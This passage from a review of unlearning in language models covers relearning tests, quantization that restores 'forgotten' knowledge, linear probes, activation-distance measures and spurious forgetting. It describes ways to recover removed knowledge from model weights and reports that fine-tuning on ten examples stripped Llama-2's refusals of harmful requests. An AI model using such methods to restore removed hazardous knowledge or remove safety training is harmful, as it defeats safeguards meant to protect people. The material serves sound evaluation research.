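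Two experiments on pretrained knowledge also gave mixed results. In one, the model had forgotten the answers to questions about Harry Potter. Training it on similarly worded questions about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes restored good answers, while training it on a text that contained some of the answers had little effect. In the other, the forgotten text came from a review of enzymes that help control blood pressure. Yoon and colleagues copied its sentences and replaced the informative words with unrelated ones such as "stalactites" and "kayaks". Training on this nonsense restored almost all of the model's performance on five questions about the review. But the nonsense still included the name of one of the enzymes, so it shared some of the review's topic as well as its wording.

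### Unlearning in varied wording

If unlearning mostly suppresses a stock phrase, removing that phrase from the unlearning data should help. Yoon and colleagues try this with a method they call syntactic diversification. They use GPT-4o to rewrite the forget-set questions in different forms, then discard versions that change the meaning or are too similar to one another. One rewritten question begins with "Someone born in Kuwait City" and ends by asking who it was. The rewriting lowers the similarity between the forget set and the syntactic relearning set from 0.45 to 0.22.

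Unlearning then suppressed names and stock phrases about equally. After 50 or more steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, relearning no longer recovered any names, and neither did supplying the opening phrase. Paraphrases from a smaller open model, Llama 3 8B, worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

The method also did less damage to the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to keep. Word overlap with the correct answers about them was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning on the original questions. But 0.41 is barely above the 0.36 that Maini and colleagues measured for a model that had never seen TOFU's authors. After diversified unlearning, the model had therefore lost most of what it knew about the retained authors too, and this general damage may be part of the reason why the forgotten names didn't return. Yoon and colleagues also used the same kind of name questions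 for relearning as before, but an attacker who knew about the defence could vary their wording.

The syntax account does not easily explain Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays. The birthday statements all give a name and a year in much the same way, so retraining on some should have brought back the others, but it recovered almost nothing after unlearning with gradient difference. One possible reason is that the unlearning data already varied the wording. The published examples give each birthday in three forms, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965" and "In 1965, Aidan Li was born". But the pretrained facts also came in several wordings, and retraining recovered most of them, so varied wording is probably not enough to remove what a model learned in its original training.

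## What do the weights and activations show when the answers show nothing?

A tester who has an unlearned model's weights can look for hidden knowledge without rewording a question or training the model on new text. The simplest way is to round each weight to one of a few allowed values. This is called quantization, and companies routinely use it to reduce the memory a model needs.

### What rounding undoes

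In a common scheme with $N$ bits per weight, the largest weight in a block sets the rounding step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose the step at 4 bits is 0.1. An original weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3. If unlearning moves it to 0.34, it still rounds to 0.3, so the update vanishes. At 8 bits the step is 16 times smaller, and the two weights round to about 0.319 and 0.338, which preserves nearly all of the update.

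Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether rounding a model's weights brings forgotten knowledge back. They used MUSE, an unlearning benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and models fine-tuned on these texts. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, which a different group developed. They ran each method alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for changing the model's word probabilities on that set.

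The table gives their results for the novels. Both scores measure word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The first compares the model's continuation of a passage with the book's text, and the second compares its answers to questions about the book with the correct answers.

| Model | Continuation, full precision | Continuation, 8-bit | Continuation, 4-bit | Questions, full precision | Questions, 4-bit |
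|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Retain model | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 |
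| NPO with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 34.2 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed little, but rounding them to 4 bits undid most of the forgetting in the versions that protect retained knowledge. Zhang and colleagues report that, averaged over both datasets, these versions at full precision kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove, and at 4 bits they kept 83%. On the news articles, the results were almost the same with GPTQ and AWQ, two other rounding schemes that use a sample of general text to reduce rounding errors.

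The percentages depend on what the tester divides by. For gradient ascent with the penalty, the paper reports that retention of the novels rose from 13% to 89%. The 89% is $75.6/85.3$, the rounded unlearned model's score divided by the rounded original's. Dividing by the full-precision original's score would give 76%. The first comparison is better for judging how much of the unlearning rounding reversed, because rounding damages the original model too. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a much smaller rise for the news articles, from 13% to 54%. Dividing the same continuation scores by those of the rounded original gives 92% instead of 54%. Their scores for the standard methods are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so this isn't an independent replication.

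This is cleaner evidence of suppression than most relearning tests provide. Plain rounding uses nothing except the unlearned weights, so it can't supply a missing fact. In the notation of Deeb and Roger's criterion,

$$I(Q(U(\theta)), Y) \le I(U(\theta), Y),$$

because processing the weights can't add information about the answer $Y$. Any knowledge in the rounded model beyond what a retain model has must already have been in the unlearned one.

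The effect seems weaker for knowledge from a model's original training. Zhang and colleagues also tested RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people, on which the original model scored 76.4. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 27.6, and 4-bit rounding then raised it to 49.3, recovering 44% of the loss. With NPO, rounding recovered only 16%.

### Why gentle updates are the most exposed

Unlearning methods that protect other knowledge do so mainly by keeping the weights close to their original values. MUSE's unlearning runs use a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$, compared with $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in the original training of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the retain term limits the changes further. Rounding is most likely to erase small changes like these. Plain gradient ascent has no such restraint, and its forgetting survived 4-bit rounding, but the model also could no longer answer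 questions about retained material.

Whether an update survives rounding also depends on how close the weight is to a rounding boundary. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) state that an update survives exactly when it carries the weight across a boundary. With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.36 crosses the boundary at 0.35, and its rounded value goes from 0.3 to 0.4. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.02 will carry about a fifth of them across. Each of these moves by 0.1, so the average change across all the weights is still 0.02. Rounding therefore replaces many small changes with fewer, larger ones, and the forgetting lasts only if it withstands that disturbance.

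Wang and colleagues argue that unlearning often can't survive small changes to the weights, because the unlearned model sits in a narrow basin of the forget loss. When they moved the weights in random directions, the forget loss rose quickly, while the retain loss changed much less. But a random disturbance doesn't explain why the rounded models are so close to the rounded original. After gradient ascent with the penalty, 4-bit rounding raised the score on retained news from 23.1 to 45.8, near the rounded original's 48.2. Rounding normally lowers such scores, so here it must have undone some of the damage from unlearning.

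The learning rate can't be the whole explanation either. The fine-tuning that taught the models these texts also used a rate of $10^{-5}$, but 4-bit rounding left most of the memorised Harry Potter text in place. That training included the retain set, so it probably moved the weights further. Rounding may also disrupt forgetting more easily than it disrupts knowledge.

### Updates that survive rounding

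Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, raises the learning rate to $10^{-4}$ and updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. With NPO and retain training, it lowered the continuation score on the novels after 4-bit rounding from 66.0 to 0. With NPO and the penalty, it lowered that score from 70.9 to 16.1, close to the retain model's 13.6. The resulting model had stopped reciting the books but could still answer questions about them, scoring 36.9 against the original model's 36.8 after rounding. SURE can also do serious damage, and with gradient difference it reduced a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2.

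Abitante and colleagues freeze the original weights and train a small add-on matrix for each layer, which allows a higher learning rate. They merge the add-ons into the weights before rounding. With NPO and retain training on the novels, this raised the score on retained knowledge after 4-bit rounding from 50.2 to 58.1. Wang and colleagues simulate the rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning, and update only a few layers. On questions about the news articles, their version of NPO with the penalty scored 29.3 after 4-bit rounding, compared with 53.7 for the standard version. SURE also scored 29.3.

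Two papers that introduce newer unlearning methods also test them under rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), one forgetting score on the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8 at 4 bits, but a rounded retain model scored 35.4. These results show that a method can withstand rounding, but they are weak evidence that it removed the knowledge, because any sufficiently large update will survive rounding, whether or not it removed anything.

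### What a linear probe can show

The activations may also contain information that never reaches the answer. To look for it, a tester can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The tester records the activations $h$ at one layer while the model reads a statement, such as "Al-Kuwaiti won the Prix Goncourt", and fits a vector $v$ and a number $b$ so that

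$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe also works on statements about other authors, whom it wasn't trained on, then that layer contains information that separates true statements from false ones.

This doesn't prove that the model can use the information. The later layers may not use the probe's direction $v$. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), for example, the features in a network's last layer still separate the forgotten classes, but the final classifier no longer fits those features. The probe may also have learned something other than the fact. A probe for birthplaces could succeed on Al-Kuwaiti by matching "Kuwaiti" with "Kuwait City". Running the same probe on a retain model would reveal this.

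*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes that comparison for image classifiers. It froze the networks produced by seven unlearning methods and trained a new final layer on all the images, including the forgotten class with its original labels. Several networks that had scored zero on the forgotten class could then recognise it again. But the new layer may have learned to recognise the class from those labels, using features the network had learned from other images. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network retained information about the class, unless it exceeds the score of the network retrained without that class.

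An early test compared Llama-2 with a version that had unlearned Harry Potter. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on each layer of both models. The probes did about equally well on both models on easy questions, with a small gap on hard ones. But they were more accurate than the original Llama-2's answers. They either found information that even the original model didn't use or learned something from the labels, so their accuracy can't show how much the unlearned model could say.

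### CodeUnlearn-Bench

Models that write code memorise how to call functions in software libraries, and some of those calls later become obsolete. For example, the data library pandas removed its `append` method for tables in 2023 in favour of `concat`, so a developer may want a model to stop writing the old call. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) introduces CodeUnlearn-Bench, which tests whether unlearning does more than stop a model from writing obsolete calls. Its six kinds of test range from direct prompts to a probe at every layer.

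The experiments covered four unlearning recipes on quantized code models with about seven billion parameters:

- ordinary fine-tuning;
- gradient ascent with a retain term;
- an existing method called ReLearn;
- a method that subtracts a weighted change from the model's weights.

After every recipe, linear probes distinguished obsolete calls from current ones about as well as in the original model. A little further fine-tuning also made the models write the obsolete calls again, in two model families and for two libraries.

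The paper concludes that the recipes suppress the obsolete calls without erasing the model's information about them. The return of those calls is better evidence for this than the probes, which might separate obsolete from current calls by spelling alone. A developer may also want the model to retain the distinction, since it could then recognise old code and update it.

In a test on two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, the result depended heavily on what the probe had to predict. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that after unlearning, a probe could still distinguish two contrasting kinds of prompt with 93% to 99% accuracy, compared with 99% before. Another probe was meant to predict the items on which the original model would give in, which is closer to the behaviour itself. It did little better than chance even on the original model, so it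 couldn't show whether unlearning had removed anything.

### When probes find nothing

A failed probe is not evidence of removal either. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models score poorly even though other methods can still elicit the knowledge. For example, Jang and colleagues found no meaningful information after RMU using classifiers, but Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's accuracy by training it on five abstracts. This is probably because RMU pushes the activations on dangerous topics towards a random vector, which can hide the information from a linear classifier at the affected layers while the weights that produce it stay largely the same. Researchers have also undone this kind of redirection by shifting the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

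### How far the activations have moved

A tester can measure how much unlearning has changed the activations as a whole, rather than look for one fact. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether such measurements predict which models will recover. In their main experiments, they removed paper abstracts and code from Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, in one request or in up to 100 successive ones, then tried to restore the model by relearning.

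They fed the same texts to the model before and after unlearning and compared the activations at each layer. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment, checks whether texts with similar activations in the original model still have similar activations afterwards. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the pattern is unchanged. Another uses principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. If $\Delta_{i,1}$ and $\Delta_{i,2}$ are the changes in the average activation at layer $i$ along the original model's first two components, the mean distance over $L$ layers is

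$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\Delta_{i,1}^2 + \Delta_{i,2}^2}.$$

After a single request, these measures barely changed, and relearning often restored the lost performance. The next table shows the results after 100 requests with gradient ascent. The original model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy after relearning (%) | Distance after unlearning | Distance after relearning |
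|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16.8 | 80.8 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.05 | 2.1 | 133.2 | 104.6 |

All three models seemed to have forgotten most of the material. Before any relearning, the distance already separated the two models that would recover it from the one that wouldn't. But the third model's accuracy on the material it was meant to retain was zero after unlearning and only 1.8% after relearning, so unlearning had ruined the model rather than removing only the targeted material.

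The distance is also hard to use on a new model. Xu and colleagues say that these warning signs are consistent across models and methods, but their own results include some awkward cases:

| Model and method | Learning rate | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 40.4 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 33.9 | 0.2 |
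| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.3 | 43.6 |

The Qwen model recovered after moving farther than a Llama model that did not recover. This may be because typical activation sizes differ between models. Even among versions of the Llama model, the NPO version moved half as far as the milder gradient-ascent version but recovered much less. The distance seems useful for comparing runs of one method on one model, but no single threshold separates recoverable from permanent forgetting.

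Another of their experiments shows that a model's failure to recover answers after rounding is weak evidence of forgetting. After 100 unlearning requests at a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-6}$, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set was zero, and it stayed at zero after 4-bit rounding. Paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak and five worked examples raised it to 0.03% at most. Relearning on the forget set raised it to 78.2%. The unlearning had moved the activations by a distance of 31.7, apparently too far for rounding to reverse.

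Relearning on the forget set can teach the material again, so the runs with unrelated text are more informative. Unrelated text equal in size to a tenth of the forget set restored almost nothing (0.02%), but an amount equal to the whole set brought accuracy to 65.7%. Some of that accuracy may come from general skill at predicting abstracts and code, but how much is unclear without a retain model.

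The same dependence on the amount and kind of training data weakens the one result that resembles targeted removal. Xu and colleagues combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. In one run, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 55.9% on retained material. Further training on retained text half the size of the forget set raised forget-set accuracy only to 46.9%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is needed because the plain gradient-ascent model had also appeared unrecoverable after training on a small amount of unrelated text, but regained most of its accuracy with ten times as much.

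## Do models also seem to forget when nobody asked them to?

When fine-tuning makes a model worse at old tasks, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. The new training may overwrite the weights that held the old knowledge, but some of the losses happen too fast, and reverse too easily, for overwriting to fully explain them.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The model initially refused every request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an obedient agent, it refused none. Fine-tuning on ten refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. It seems unlikely that so few examples erased the original safety training and then rebuilt it, though refusing is a simple habit that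 ten examples might teach even to a model that had never had it. Facts make a better test, because a model can't learn one person's birthday from ten examples about other people.

### Recognising the task

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan propose that a model has to infer which task a prompt poses before it can do the task, and that fine-tuning biases this inference. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, separate the two steps in a formula. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\tau$ for the task, it is

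$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid \tau, x)\,P(\tau \mid x)\,d\tau.$$

Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time when it performs the right task and never when it performs a different one. If it has a 0.9 probability of performing the right task, its accuracy is about 86%. If fine-tuning lowers that probability to 0.2, accuracy falls to 19%, even though the model is as good at the task as before.

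Kotha and colleagues use this idea to recover lost abilities with a technique they call conjugate prompting. The tester changes the prompt so that it no longer resembles the fine-tuning data, then reverses the change in the model's answer. If the fine-tuning was in English, for instance, the tester can translate the prompt into another language and translate the answer back.

They also studied the idea with synthetic regression problems, which make it easy to see why it could work. Suppose a model can continue a list of number pairs from any line $y = wx$ and is then fine-tuned only on lines with slopes of 1, 2 and 3. Given pairs from a line with slope 2.2, the model may now treat the slope as 2 and predict 20 for $x = 10$. If the tester multiplies every $y$ in the prompt by 10, the slope becomes 22, far from any slope in the fine-tuning data. The model may then go back to fitting the line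 and predict 220, which the tester divides by 10 to get the correct answer, 22. Multiplying and dividing by 10 can't teach a model to fit a line, so that ability must have survived the fine-tuning.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the same bias inside the network. They gave a model worked examples of a task and found the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that contributed most to correct answers. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the task's function vector. They then fine-tuned four models on sequences of new tasks and edited the activations while the models answered questions from older tests, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a description.

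In one experiment, adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag raised the score by 7.3 points on average. In another, subtracting the vector of the most recently trained task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The subtraction is better evidence that the ability survived, because its vector comes from a different task and so can't supply information about how to do HellaSwag. The added vector does supply such information, and Jiang and colleagues report the addition's best result from five layers, which slightly overstates its benefit.

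In one of their experiments, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on a sequence of classification tasks lowered its HellaSwag score from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples in the prompt, and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five worked examples. This is hard to explain if the model merely failed to recognise the task, because the examples should then have helped. Jiang and colleagues think that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to examples with the wrong function. This is possible, but the model may also have lost some of its ability to learn from examples.

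### Synthetic biographies

Zheng and colleagues introduced the term spurious forgetting. To study it with facts, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, and used 120,000 of them in the main experiment. One is Curtis Chase Emley, born on May 28, 1952. They trained a new model in three stages:

1. They trained it on statements about 100,000 of the people.
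2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people.
3. They fine-tuned it on questions about another 20,000 people, whom it had never seen.

In the third stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps. To test how much the model still knew, the researchers took copies of it at many points, trained each copy for one epoch on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the training questions don't contain the tested answers. The copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and even those from the end of the third stage reached 96%. Guessing can't explain this, since there are 300 possible universities and 67,200 possible birthdays.

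The proposed explanation is that the early steps undo the model's "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to the questions. Those steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the second stage had, which fits the idea that they reversed that stage's changes. The later steps moved the weights in quite different directions, especially in the bottom layers (nearest the input).

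They also give a simplified mathematical account of how an update can change a network's output without destroying what was there. Let a layer turn inputs $X$ into outputs $Y = WX$, and suppose training adds a change $\Delta W$ with $W^\top \Delta W = 0$. The outputs then change by $\Delta Y = \Delta W X$, and

$$Y^\top \Delta Y = X^\top W^\top \Delta W X = 0.$$

The change is orthogonal to all the old outputs, so projecting the new outputs onto the space of the old ones would recover $Y$ exactly. But the rest of the network was trained on $Y$ without the change, so it may respond wrongly. The proof applies to linear layers, and in the actual model the updates were only roughly orthogonal, mainly in the bottom layers.

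Zheng and colleagues tried freezing the bottom layers during the third stage because the harmful changes seemed to begin there. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with this remedy and with others.

| Method | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Training on old examples that the model generates | 18.9 | 99.9 |
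| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing seven bottom layers and stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Mixing in 20% of the old questions | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Mixing in 50% of the old questions | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing worked best among the methods that need no old data, but it reached only 44%, compared with 96% in the recovery test after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the knowledge was in the weights, and freezing made less than half of it available.

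Freezing also limits what a model can learn. Freezing six layers reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 99.8% to 1.2% in the experiment with the obedient agent, but in a test of inserting new facts into a model, it lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%.

The poor result for generated examples doesn't seem to hold for every model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and that text generated by the model works as well as real data. In the biography experiment, fewer than 20% of the generated examples were usable, and the model had made up nearly half of them. A model that writes plausible general text may still be unable to reproduce exact facts about thousands of invented people.

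### A collapse that partly reverses itself

All of these recovery tests involve some intervention, such as a new prompt, an edit to the activations or more training on old questions. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where old facts came back while the model kept training only on new ones.

They also used invented biographies. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, so Boston, for example, might appear as a hometown in only one half. A small language model learned facts about two groups of 2,000 people, with group A's answers all drawn from one half and group B's from the other. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people and measured recall, the share of old facts for which it gave the right first token.

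Recall of the old facts declined slowly when the new answers came from both halves. When they came only from B's half, recall of B was mostly unaffected at first, but recall of A went through three phases. In one version of the model, recall of A fell from nearly 100% to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93%, and then gradually declined to 75%. The training never included facts about A, so the facts that returned must have survived the initial drop.

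A simpler version of the model, without the usual feedforward layers, collapsed further, to 12%. But for 86% of A's facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half. In most of its errors, the model ranked cities from the other half above a correct answer like Boston.

### How old facts move together

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller network that stores facts as pairs. Each fact has a key, which represents the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key of fact $i$ is

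$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the same for all facts and $e_i$ is a random direction for this one. In the biographies, every question about a hometown has a similar form, which corresponds to $\mu$, and the person's name corresponds to $e_i$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common.

A weight matrix turns each key into a hidden state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. A normalization step then rescales it to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into probabilities for the answers. Nearly all language models contain similar normalization steps.

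**Collapse.** Let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of the loss for new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state, and let $n_B$ be the number of new facts. Gradient descent changes the hidden state of an old fact $a$ at the rate

$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta_B.$$

Each new fact moves the old one in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Random directions in a high-dimensional space barely overlap, so $k_b^\top k_a$ is close to $\alpha$ for every pair. The movement is therefore approximately proportional to $\alpha$ times the average gradient $\bar\delta_B$, which is the same for all old facts, so they move together, and faster if $\alpha$ is larger.

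The average gradient is large at first because the new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary, while the model's guesses are spread over both. Training on each new fact therefore shifts the model's guesses towards that half, and the answers for A, which are in the other half, become less likely. At the lowest point, the small network recalled only 17% of A's facts, although for 93% of them the correct answer still ranked first within its half.

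**Recovery.** The shift helps the model predict the new facts at first, but once the model has learned them individually, it predicts them better if the shift shrinks. Normalization keeps the total length fixed, so a longer shared shift shortens the part that identifies the individual fact. For example, if the shift is as long as the individual part and at right angles to it, normalization shrinks the individual part to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of its former length.

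A single equation describes this if all new facts have equally long shared and individual parts:

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma(\sigma\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Here $s$ is the length of the shift, $\sigma$ is the length of the individual part, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The margin $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. Early in training, $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative, so both terms make the shift grow. The shared margin soon falls to nearly zero, because the shared direction can select the right half but not the right answer within it. When the individual margin becomes positive, $\dot s$ turns negative and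 the shift shrinks.

The reversal comes late because shared changes happen much faster than individual ones. In the simulations, which used $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 new facts, the average gradient enters every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, while a new fact's own gradient enters its own state with a weight of 1/128, 64 times smaller.

**Erosion.** The keys also have small random overlaps, which move each old fact in its own direction. Nothing in the equations reverses these movements, so they add up as long as the new facts produce errors. Recovery is also incomplete because the force that shrinks the shift fades as the errors disappear, and because the second matrix keeps a bias towards the new half. Freezing that matrix raised recall after recovery from 56% to 61%.

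The full pattern needed three ingredients: keys with shared structure, new answers concentrated in one part of the vocabulary, and normalization.

| Change to the small network or its data | Effect on A |
|---|---|
| Keys share much less | slow forgetting, no collapse |
| New answers come from the whole vocabulary | slow forgetting, no collapse |
| No normalization | collapse without recovery |

### Undoing the shift

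If the shift causes the collapse, removing it should bring the old facts back. In the small network, Palit and colleagues removed the part of the weight change that acts on $\mu$. When recall was at its lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to only 91%, because erosion had begun to damage individual facts.

A test on the language model averaged the change in output scores over all of A's facts about one attribute, then subtracted that average from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only a slow decline. The correction is the same for every person in A, so it can't contain the information that one of them comes from Boston and another from somewhere else.

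Including a few old facts in the training data also helped, but mainly against the collapse. When the researchers mixed 16 of A's 128 facts into the small network's training, the lowest recall of the other 112 rose from 17% to 50%, while their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%. So tests that retrain a model on some old facts and measure recall of others can reverse a shared shift, but they do little for facts that have eroded one by one.

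### A pretrained model

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on 422 facts from its original training. They fine-tuned it on new facts, either randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages for invented people, or the manufacturers of real but little-known products. None of the new answers shared a first token with the answer to a tracked old fact.

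They also tried to undo the shift by editing the weights. A weight change is a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of simpler matrices, each with one input direction and one output direction. They removed the largest one from the change in each of 112 weight matrices. The table gives recall as a percentage. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts.

| New facts | Step | Old facts | Old facts after the edit | New facts | New facts after the edit |
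|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

With invented people, recall of old facts collapsed before the model had learned almost any new ones. Some old facts returned later, but recall was still only 38% at step 400. With real products, recall did not recover. Palit and colleagues' explanation is that a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker, so the shared direction still helps with the new facts and training does not remove it. They acknowledge that the two kinds of facts also differ in other ways, and they tested only this one pretrained model.

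The edit brought back many old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. It requires the original weights, because the researchers have to know what changed. The edit also undoes part of the new learning, but it does more than return the model to an earlier point in training. When the edited model and the ordinary one both recalled 34% of the new product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%.

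### When the knowledge really erodes

Fine-tuning can at first only hide what a model learned earlier, but continued fine-tuning can eventually destroy it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of the expansion rules.

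The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules. But when a deleted rule appeared in the input, they still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer. Unlike Palit and colleagues' old facts, the deleted rules didn't return to the output during fine-tuning. This makes sense because every new training sequence reinforces the rules that remain.

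Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random noise in the weight updates. Their training method makes each update about as large as the learning rate $\eta$. Over $t$ steps, a weight moves about $\eta t$ if the updates all point the same way, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their directions are random. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression should take 10 times as many steps and the loss of internal representations 100 times as many. Their measurements at three learning rates followed both rules.

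In a natural-language test, a model was trained on English and French passages and then on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that. If French was reintroduced before the deterioration, the model recovered it immediately; if afterwards, the model relearned it much less readily. Larger models for writing code showed a similar delay only in some cases.

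The grammar experiment also shows that relearning can be slow even when the knowledge is still there, which is a problem for using relearning speed to measure what a model has kept. The longer models had been fine-tuned, the longer they took to relearn the deleted rules, even while a probe could still read the relevant information almost perfectly. For the lowest level of the grammar, relearning was slower than learning from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression. This comparison used only one random seed.

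### The timing of a test

A single measurement can give a very misleading picture of fine-tuning's effects. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, recall was 53% at step 30, peaked at 93%, and later fell to 75%. A tester who measured only at step 30 would have concluded that nearly half of the facts were gone, while one who measured only at the peak would have missed the later decline.

There is also no fixed number of steps after which a test becomes safe. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, the lowest point in recall moved from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With a quarter as many new people, it had learned 89% by the lowest point. A tester therefore has to measure recall repeatedly during training to recognise a temporary collapse.

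Palit and colleagues demonstrated their mechanism in models fine-tuned on new facts, and it may not apply to deliberate unlearning. In their experiments, the old facts were absent from the training data, and their representations changed only through overlap with the new ones. Gradient difference and NPO train directly on the facts to be forgotten, so each fact's own gradient also changes its representation. These changes may be harder to reverse than a shift shared across facts. RMU looks more like the mechanism Palit and colleagues described, since it pushes the activations for all forgotten material in one direction. But its loss favors that shift throughout training, so there is no obvious reason for the shift to reverse on its own.

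## When does a recovery test supply the knowledge itself?

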